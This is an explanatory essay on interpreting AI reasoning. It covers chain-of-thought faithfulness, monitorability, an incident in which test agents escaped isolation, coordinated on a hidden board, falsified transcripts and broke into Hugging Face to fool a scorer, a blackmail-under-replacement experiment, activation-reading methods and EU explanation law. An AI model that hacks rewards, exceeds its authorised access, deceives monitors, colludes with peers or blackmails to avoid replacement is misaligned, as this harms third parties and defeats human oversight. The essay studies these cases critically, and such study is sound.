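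This is less convincing than it sounds. If each run has a chance p of acknowledging the hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the single-run test on the science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 17% of its switched answers. With p = 0.17 and k = 16, the formula gives 95%. For the XML hint, p was about 0.004, which gives 7%. Chance would therefore produce roughly the steep rise seen for the professor hint and the nearly flat line seen for the XML hint, although Zaman and Srivastava take this difference as evidence against chance. In any case, a person who relies on an answer normally sees only one run.

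Another language model classified whether each text acknowledged the hint, so the counts depend on its accuracy. Zaman and Srivastava checked 100 of its classifications by hand. It had found only 31% of the acknowledgements, and only 36% of those it reported were real. The missed and false acknowledgements nearly cancel out in the totals, but individual classifications are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the results were similar.

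### An open path and a closed one

One of Zaman and Srivastava's examples shows how the two criteria can give different results. The question is what kind of electrical path a computer needs to operate, and the options are magical, closed, broken and open. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed", and chose "closed". With an XML hint, it wrote that electricity needs an unobstructed path and chose "open". The reasoning contains no mention of the hint, so it is unfaithful by the usual criterion.

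To find out whether the text did any work, a researcher can combine each version of the question with each version of the reasoning and record how likely the model is to choose "open". Zaman and Srivastava used this method, called causal mediation analysis, but they don't give figures for single questions, so the ones below are invented:

| Question | Reasoning placed before the answer | Probability of "open" |
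|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | "Complete, or closed" | 2% |
| With the hint | "Complete, or closed" | 12% |
| Without the hint | "Unobstructed" | 72% |
| With the hint | "Unobstructed" | 90% |

Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 10 points, which is the hint's direct effect. Leaving the hint out but inserting the new reasoning raises it by 70 points, which is the indirect effect. With these numbers, most of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. By this criterion, the reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it never mentions the hint.

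The measured indirect effect of the professor's opinion was reliably above zero in all three small models. XML hints mostly had a larger direct effect, so the reasoning that followed them often contributed less to the answer than in the invented example. Visual marks mostly affected the answer through the written reasoning. In one larger model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning after an XML hint made the hinted answer less likely.

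Zaman and Srivastava also looked for the hint inside the models using the logit lens, a technique that converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would favour if the model had to produce output at that point. They found words related to the hint near the beginning of numbered steps and around words like "however", in texts that never included those hint-related words. They examined only the places where such words had appeared, so their results don't show how common this is, but they do suggest that the hint was still affecting the model while it was writing.

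The argument about the computer relies on two meanings of "open". A road is open if nothing blocks it, but a circuit is open if it has a gap, which stops the current. Anyone who knows this can reject the answer just by reading the text. But neither the text nor the mediation test shows why the model moved from "complete" to "unobstructed". The researchers knew why only because they had planted the hint.

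Zaman and Srivastava are right that written steps can affect a model's answer even when they don't mention the hint. They accept that the hint test usefully measures what models report, and the dispute is partly over whether to call that faithfulness. For someone who wants to know whether an improper influence affected an answer, such as a postcode in a loan decision, the omission matters most, even if the influence worked through plausible written steps.

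### What makes written reasoning less informative

A practical version of this problem is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can detect misbehaviour by an AI agent. Researchers call this monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. Average monitorability hardly changed over two training runs, but on some tasks, including questions with a planted hint, the reasoning became shorter and monitorability fell.

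On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which studies what drives such changes using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. An ordinary model can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next, so for a long problem it has to write down intermediate results, which people can read. A model that can do more of the calculation without writing can leave more of it out of the text.

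The second measure is controllability, or how far a model can deliberately shape its written reasoning. If a model has this control, the text is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. OpenAI tested this in March 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and found that models had little control.

Pachocki and colleagues found that models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it tends to fall as developers build better models. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Controllability can increase with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and with training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

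The link between these measures and actual monitoring is weak. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors in separate trials, and the researchers stress that control does not prove deceit. The magazine also describes a trade-off that OpenAI had identified earlier. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. A company that handles millions of requests therefore has an economic reason to choose the larger model, even though it is harder to monitor.

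Training can also damage written reasoning more directly, because rewarding reasoning for looking good may make it more plausible without making it more faithful. OpenAI tries to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning, but disclosed that it had accidentally done so with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it would expect enough pressure of this kind to do harm. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

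### More calculation between the words

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, brought unwritten reasoning into the news. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* first reported that the model's design would reveal less of its "thinking". *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) explains the technique, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer.

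In an ordinary transformer, information passes through each layer once before the model produces a token. A looped transformer sends it through the same block of layers several times. For example, a 30-layer model that runs its middle ten layers five times does 70 layers' worth of calculation for each token. The results of each pass go back into the block as numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

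Models could already reason without writing down every step. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used the fact that Dallas is in Texas to reach the state's capital, Austin, without writing "Texas". Loops allow more of this unwritten reasoning, and researchers who want to follow the extra steps have to go back to recording activations and naming features.

In Astra's model card, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits “monitorability” has tumbled for its new Astra model*). Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*, describes the trade as greater capability in return for more thinking that humans can't oversee.

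Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the first reports by saying that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder anyway, for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Both claims are consistent with the model card, because a fall in monitorability doesn't show how much the loops contributed to it. But the study he co-wrote two months later lists some architectural changes among the things that improve unwritten reasoning, so architecture explains at least part of the general trend.

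Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard would need a good measure of how much reasoning a model leaves unwritten, and the November study used only proxies.

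### Whether the text helps a monitor

Reading a model's reasoning can still be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Exame also mentions tests, published at the machine learning conference ICML, in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the actions.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed more violations when it read the full reasoning along with the record of actions, much as a good explanation can sway a human reader. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

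These findings are compatible if we give different kinds of statement different weight. When a model writes that it is about to break a rule, a monitor has good reason to check what it did next. An innocent explanation deserves much less weight, and so does silence, because models in the hint experiments often left out something that had changed their answers. The record of actions can confirm or refute an admission. It is also the best test of an innocent explanation, and a monitor loses that test if it finds the explanation persuasive enough not to check the record.

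Even a clear statement such as "this may be a test" needs interpreting. In another OpenAI study from November 2026, researchers counted how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. According to Exame, the rate ranged by model from 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, and from 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The count establishes only how often the words appeared. A model may have an internal state that represents being tested, or it may merely produce such sentences when a prompt resembles text about evaluations. Even if the state exists, it may not be the reason for what the model does next. Exame also notes that the count proves neither consciousness nor deliberate concealment.

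Researchers have started to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The quantity behind it is called mutual information:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left after reading the reasoning R. If two outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit, so reasoning scores one bit if it settles which output will follow and zero if it leaves the odds at 50–50. The method needs no labelled examples or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

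Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, each for a different reason, and monitoring improved in all three. In models without this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the final answer depend more on the reasoning. However, the reward does not directly require the reasoning to state what caused the answer. "The path must be unobstructed" makes the answer "open" very easy to predict, so that sentence would score well even though it doesn't mention the hint.

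## Why AI agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Without being told to, hundreds of the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent has to use a known flaw in a program to reach a secret string, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. About 1,200 agents used this message board over the next few days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They got into parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Nearly all of these agents ran on a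 research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and about 5% ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

Asking why the attack happened can mean asking what made it possible, how training produced a model that would do it, or what the agents were trying to achieve. OpenAI has tried to answer all three questions, and two outside organisations concentrated on the third.

### The surviving record

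Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which contain each agent's commands, the results and its raw written reasoning. The three investigators estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board that week.

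The record of this incident is unusually rich, but parts of it are false. The agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and at least 96 transcripts contain such substitutions. All the substitutions that investigators found were small, obvious tests, and more careful ones would have been harder to find.

Many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol, asked to review the case, suggested that the first copy may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but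 they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. So they had a great deal of text but no activations, and they could not test whether changing something would make the agents behave differently.

### The scorer or the answers

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right one. OpenAI's version of the scorer would have accepted it, because it checked only the flag. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by any route except the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its transcript already contained a flag it should not have had.

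According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier ExploitGym runs that would contain clues. To check this, the investigators had Sol tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
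|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have been tagged with both of the top two reasons, so the tags do not show which one mattered more. Sol also picked a main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two categories overlap, since an agent might read another agent's run to learn about the scorer.

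The agents' actions before the attack are better evidence. From the evening of 9 July, most activity on the board aimed to make cheating look legitimate, by tampering with the target programs and transcripts or by learning about the scorer. A few agents submitted their work early, which ended their runs, so that scripts they had left behind could report how the scorer operated. They would have had little reason to do this if they only wanted answers. Many agents had also concluded that their task had no solution, which would mean there was no answer to steal.

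Redwood published a short summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason, but he co-wrote the full report, so this is not independent confirmation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task as intended), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, and OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. However, the first document also reports that many agents were still working on the attack days after they had the correct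 flag, because of their reasoning about the scorer. This fits METR's account better than OpenAI's emphasis on the search for solutions.

Both activities count as reward hacking, but how to prevent a repeat depends on which one the agents were doing. Keeping solutions off the internet would not stop an agent that is looking for the scorer's code, but telling the agent exactly how the scorer works might.

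OpenAI has stronger evidence about which agents misbehaved. None of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents could also be more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

OpenAI also examined whether training had encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden software library by testing inputs against it. The agent instead broke into where the library was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. The increase in this one run makes it plausible that training encouraged the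 later attack but does not prove it, and OpenAI claims only that the training may have contributed.

### Other readings of the same evidence

Some safety researchers describe the agents as score-seeking, meaning they try to get a high score from whatever is grading them, regardless of instructions or side effects. The researchers contrast this with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims during training and testing to pursue a long-term plan. The evidence so far fits score-seeking better. The agents wrote openly about fooling the automated scorer, and searches of the transcripts found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

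The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer would not read it. This makes the reasoning more credible than a statement written for an audience, but like any chain of thought, it could still omit the real reasons for the decision.

Score-seeking is harder to reconcile with the agents that gave up their own chances. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to make the sacrifice. It believed it was poisoned and reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero", so a score-seeker might have made the same choice. But other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some described this as altruistic.

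The agents may have attacked because they were following one another, though only a quarter of those in METR's sample had joined in connection with an assignment. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this habit spread to situations where cooperation was forbidden. In one case, an agent paused because its task did not authorise harm to Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if it had received permission.

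Another possibility is that the research model searches its surroundings whenever it gets stuck, because this often worked in training. This habit would not require the model to represent a score.

These readings predict different things:

| Change to the test | An agent that wants a passing score | An agent that follows its peers | An agent that searches from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it that the scorer checks only the flag | Submits the flag and stops | Joins if others are still attacking | Keeps searching |
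| Remove the message board | Tries to fool the scorer alone | Does not attack | Keeps searching |
| Give full marks for reporting an impossible task | Reports it | Joins if others are still attacking | Keeps searching |

Wijk and colleagues could not run tests like these without the research model. The closest substitute is an evaluation that OpenAI created after the incident. In that evaluation, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for safety, but it may not help distinguish between the three kinds of agent, since all of them might respond to firm instructions.

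A single motive may also not explain every agent's behavior. Some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". Others joined but kept some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so these differences must have come largely from chance and from what each agent had read and written so far.

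### Misconfiguration and misaligned goals

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during security tests it had set up incorrectly. In a letter to the US Congress, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the letter among reasons to doubt how far Anthropic lives up to its safety commitments. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended its overall record but accepted that it could have handled the letter better.

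The original claim is flawed because a misconfiguration and a misaligned goal can both be part of the explanation. The misconfiguration explains how a model could reach a real organisation, but not why the model then attacked it. Similarly, if a warehouse manager forgets to lock up and an employee takes a laptop, the unlocked door is a cause of the theft but doesn't excuse the employee.

The employee might have a defence if they thought the laptops were free samples. Similarly, a model with good reason to believe its targets were part of an exercise might attack a real company by mistake, without having any goal its developers would object to. To support Anthropic's claim, an investigator would therefore need evidence of what the models believed about their targets, and of what they did once they had signs that the targets were real. This defence doesn't apply to the OpenAI agents, because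 many of them wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and then attacked it anyway.

### What it takes to attribute a motive

Under Dennett's intentional stance, we are justified in attributing a motive to an agent if doing so helps us predict what the agent will do. If we assume the agents wanted to fool the scorer, we can predict that they would keep working after they had the flag and that they would tamper with their transcripts, but only if we also assume they believed the scorer read transcripts. If they had known that it didn't, the same desire should have led them to submit the flag on 8 July and stop.

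The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that all interpretation works this way. In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", he asks how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter can observe what the speaker says and when, but that depends on both what the words mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter can't observe either on its own. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, and to look for meanings that make this true. The interpreter also has to fit the speaker's desires into the same account.

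The agents wrote in English, but in a compressed jargon of their own. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They say they never worked out what some phrases meant. They could understand "poisoned" only by relating it to what the agents believed about the scorer and what the agents then did to avoid seeing flags.

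Charity in Davidson's sense means making an agent intelligible, not excusing it. Sol's sympathetic summaries were the wrong kind of charity. Even the right kind can mislead, because it encourages an interpreter to find a plan where there was none. Wijk and colleagues note that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped, broadly, to find something interesting.

An explanation that predicts an action and makes it intelligible may still not identify why the agent did it. In an earlier essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason. The difference, in his view, is whether the reason caused the action. Most of the 100 agents in METR's sample had a reason to look for the scorer and a reason to look for solutions. Finding out which reason caused their actions would require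 changing their circumstances or looking inside the model.

In his 2025 paper "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence", David Chalmers proposes that researchers look inside AI systems and describe them in terms of propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. A feature named "scorer" would identify only the topic, and would not distinguish an agent that believes the scorer reads transcripts from one that doubts it or one that wants it to be true. Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's important attitudes. For an agent in the attack, the log might include beliefs that the task is impossible and that the scorer reads transcripts, and a desire to pass. Written reasoning resembles such a log, but it can leave things out.

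One objection is that this projects human psychology onto a machine. The agents learned to write from human text, so words such as "sacrifice" and "altruistic" may appear because they suit the situation, regardless of what is happening inside the model. Investigators can add to the problem. When METR had to paraphrase an agent's exclamations, it sometimes replaced them with the label "[Excitement]". It is also unclear whether a motive would belong to a single run, to the model, or to the group, because human psychology has no good equivalent for hundreds of copies of one model that pass unfinished work to each other.

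Chalmers can accept much of this, because his proposal does not require AI systems to have beliefs exactly like ours. A state that guides the system's behaviour roughly as a belief would might be enough. Somebody would still have to show that such states exist and that "belief" describes them better than a less human term. In the meantime, the incident gives a reason to keep using the word, because it is very hard to make sense of the agents spending days on work that could not improve their scores unless we say they had a false belief about the scorer.

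### Methods that put activations into words

Several recent methods translate activations directly into words. They could in principle supply entries for Chalmers's log, but each can also invent them.

Wes Gurnee and co-authors at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Like the older logit lens, it turns the activations in a middle layer into words, but it also makes an allowance for what the later layers would do. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change:

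Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

Here hⱼ is an activation in the middle layer and yᵢ is one closer to the output. If Jᵢⱼ is 2, a tiny increase in hⱼ raises yᵢ by twice as much. The table varies between texts, so researchers average it over many positions. Multiplying the averaged table by the activations h estimates their later effect, and the model's output step turns the result into a list of words.

A noisy calculation can distort the average. Suppose an activation raises the score for "Texas" by 2 at three positions in the text, but a noisy calculation at a fourth gives −10. The average is −1, so the lens would treat the activation as evidence against "Texas". Anthropic described a corrected version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. It sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight the Jacobians, which mostly means discarding the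 bad ones. It also filters spurious words out of the results.

Researchers can check a lens on questions with a known intermediate step. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" should appear in the middle layers before the model answers "Austin". In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found such steps more reliably than the original, though the company presents this as preliminary work. The check is harder to apply to motives, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A lens also ranks words for any activations, so some word always tops the list, even when no word matches what the model is representing. A list containing "scorer", "transcript" and "read" doesn't establish that the model believes the scorer reads transcripts.

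An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in whole sentences. Barez and colleagues call the underlying technique, LatentQA, an "activation verbaliser". Researchers train the oracle on activations for which they know the correct answers. In 2025, Karvonen and co-authors trained a fact or a bad tendency into a model and tested whether oracles could find it. The oracles often could, even though the model's input text did not mention it.

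This is a good test because the experimenters know what they planted. But an oracle can still guess, because it is a language model and has learned which things usually occur together. If the activations show only that an agent is attacking a server, an oracle asked about the motive may give the one that attackers have in most stories. A leading question makes this more likely. One precaution is to ask an ordinary language model the same question, giving it the same transcript but not the activations. If its answer is just as good, the oracle's answer is not evidence that the oracle read anything from the activations.

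A natural language autoencoder, another method from Anthropic, uses two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so it does not need questions or correct answers. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of text in place of the list of features.

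If the second model can rebuild the activation from the description, the description carries information about the activation, but some of its sentences may still be false. Suppose the description reads "The agent is attacking a server because it wants to pass a test". If the second model rebuilds the activation using only "attacking a server", the claim about the test doesn't affect the result, so training doesn't discourage it. The two models could also come to use ordinary words in unusual ways that help with the rebuilding but mislead a reader. To test a claim, researchers can delete it and see whether the rebuilding gets worse. They can also change the claim, insert the newly rebuilt activation into the original model, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

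These methods could be applied to the Hugging Face attack even though METR received only text. A network's activations depend on its weights and its input, so anyone with the research model and the full transcripts could run the text through the model again and recover nearly the same activations as in July. They could then examine the activations at the moment an agent decided to join, and change what it represented about the scorer. OpenAI would first have to bring the model out of storage.

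### Desperation and cheating

In April 2026, Sofroniew and co-authors at Anthropic published "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model", a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. To find a direction for "desperate", they averaged the model's activations over the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average over the stories for all the emotions.

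They then looked at how these directions affected behaviour. In one fictional scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised this to 72%, and strengthening the "calm" direction lowered it to zero.

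In another experiment, which is closer to ExploitGym, the model had to write programs that would pass tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" direction became more active as the model's attempts failed. Turning the direction up made the model much more likely to cheat by writing code that satisfied the tests without solving the problem. Sometimes its written reasoning remained composed while it cheated, so a person reading the text would have seen no sign of desperation.

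The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" make it unlikely that the researchers had simply disrupted the model. But the name "desperate" may not be quite accurate. Desperate people in stories often break rules, so the direction may partly represent "a person who will do anything". Turning it up could then encourage rule-breaking without involving anything like an emotion.

Sofroniew and co-authors speak only of *functional* emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on the model's internal representation of the emotion concept. Their experiments measure what these representations do, so they can't show whether the model feels anything. Unlike a human mood, the representations do not seem to form a lasting state of the model's own. They mostly track the emotion that matters at that point in the text,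 which may belong to the user or to a character in a story.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack may also have been desperate, since most of the tasks they discussed were ones no model had ever solved, but we can't tell from their messages. A direction for "desperate" could have been active in agents that wrote calmly, or inactive in agents that wrote in capital letters about sacrifice. Even if it was active, researchers would have to turn it down and see whether the agents still joined the attack before they could conclude that it contributed to their joining.

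## Doctors and customers who must judge an output

Most people who have to judge an output can't record activations or turn a feature down. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated her not creditworthy.

CK wanted to know how the agency had reached this result. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The agency explained nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice,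 which decided it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

### What the agency has to explain

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The court read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. Because of the word "actually", a merely plausible explanation is not enough. If the real assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency has to explain the difference.

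An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to hand over its formula, along with CK's data and the value it had assigned to each factor. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough on its own, because a customer can't be expected to understand them. She has to be able to tell which of her personal data the agency used. A company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

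Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency uses this formula and that the operator accepts anyone with 400 points or more:

Score = 200 + 2 × age + 30 × years at current address + 5 × area rating

A woman of 30 who has lived for one year in an area rated 10 gets 340 points.

| Change to her data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | Refused |
| Three years at her address instead of one | 400 | Accepted |
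| Area rated 22 instead of 10 | 400 | Accepted |
| Aged 45 instead of 30 | 370 | Refused |

She can act on the second row by staying where she is and applying again in two years. The third might give her grounds for complaint, because it means the agency marked her down for her neighbours. Both rows are true, but an agency that wanted to avoid a complaint could send her only the second. The quality of this kind of explanation therefore depends on which changes the agency chooses to include. The safest version covers every item of data that went into the score.

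With such a short formula, she could work out the table herself. A real formula may have hundreds of factors, and she may not know the operator's cut-off. But the agency can produce the table for any system, including a neural network, by rerunning the system with one input changed, so nobody has to trace the calculation. The prisoner who spotted a wrong answer on his COMPAS form needed one such rerun, with the answer corrected.

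The agency also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret was therefore incompatible with EU law. Sharing the full calculation this way also helps CK, because the authority or court can check whether the simple explanation she received matches it, which she could not do herself.

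The right covers only automated decisions, but the court reads that phrase broadly. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise a phone company could avoid the rule by having an agency calculate the score.

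Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. People affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right would be most useful where an official or a bank employee makes the decision with a system's help. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same category of systems, so customers may have to wait until then to rely on it.

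### Heat maps on chest X-rays

A doctor who gets advice from an AI model has more expertise than CK and can overrule the advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help doctors notice when they should overrule it. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states studied cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and the participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

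They first saw two cases without AI and got 73% of the diagnoses right. They then saw six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by having it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw a heat map, a coloured layer on the X-ray that marks the areas with the most influence on the prediction.

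| Predictions from | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps seem to have recovered about two of the eleven lost points. The margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or a modest benefit. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would not have made up the loss. The small advantage of heat maps with the standard model could also easily be due to chance.

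The maps did show the bias. University of Michigan Engineering's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one for a patient who did not have pneumonia. Its bright areas are on the bones, outside the lungs, because the model was using signs of age such as low bone density. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but the doctor has to work out what the model inferred from them. Someone who sees bright collarbones would have to guess that the model is estimating the patient's age and then recognise this as a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. Bright areas on the lungs are no easier to interpret, since they don't show whether the model detected an infection, fluid from a failing heart or an artefact of the scanner. Jabbour makes a similar point in the university's article, saying that clinicians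 have to understand what an explanation is communicating. An explanation can accurately reflect the model and still be useless to a busy doctor who hasn't learned to recognise a bad one.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

Other maps of this type, which researchers call saliency maps, have the opposite problem. They look convincing, but what they highlight may have little to do with what the model learned. The simplest saliency map measures how much the model's score for a category, S, would change with a tiny change in the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ:

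Eᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested such methods in two ways. First, they replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains how the trained network recognises a bird ought to change. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them but can't learn what any category looks like.

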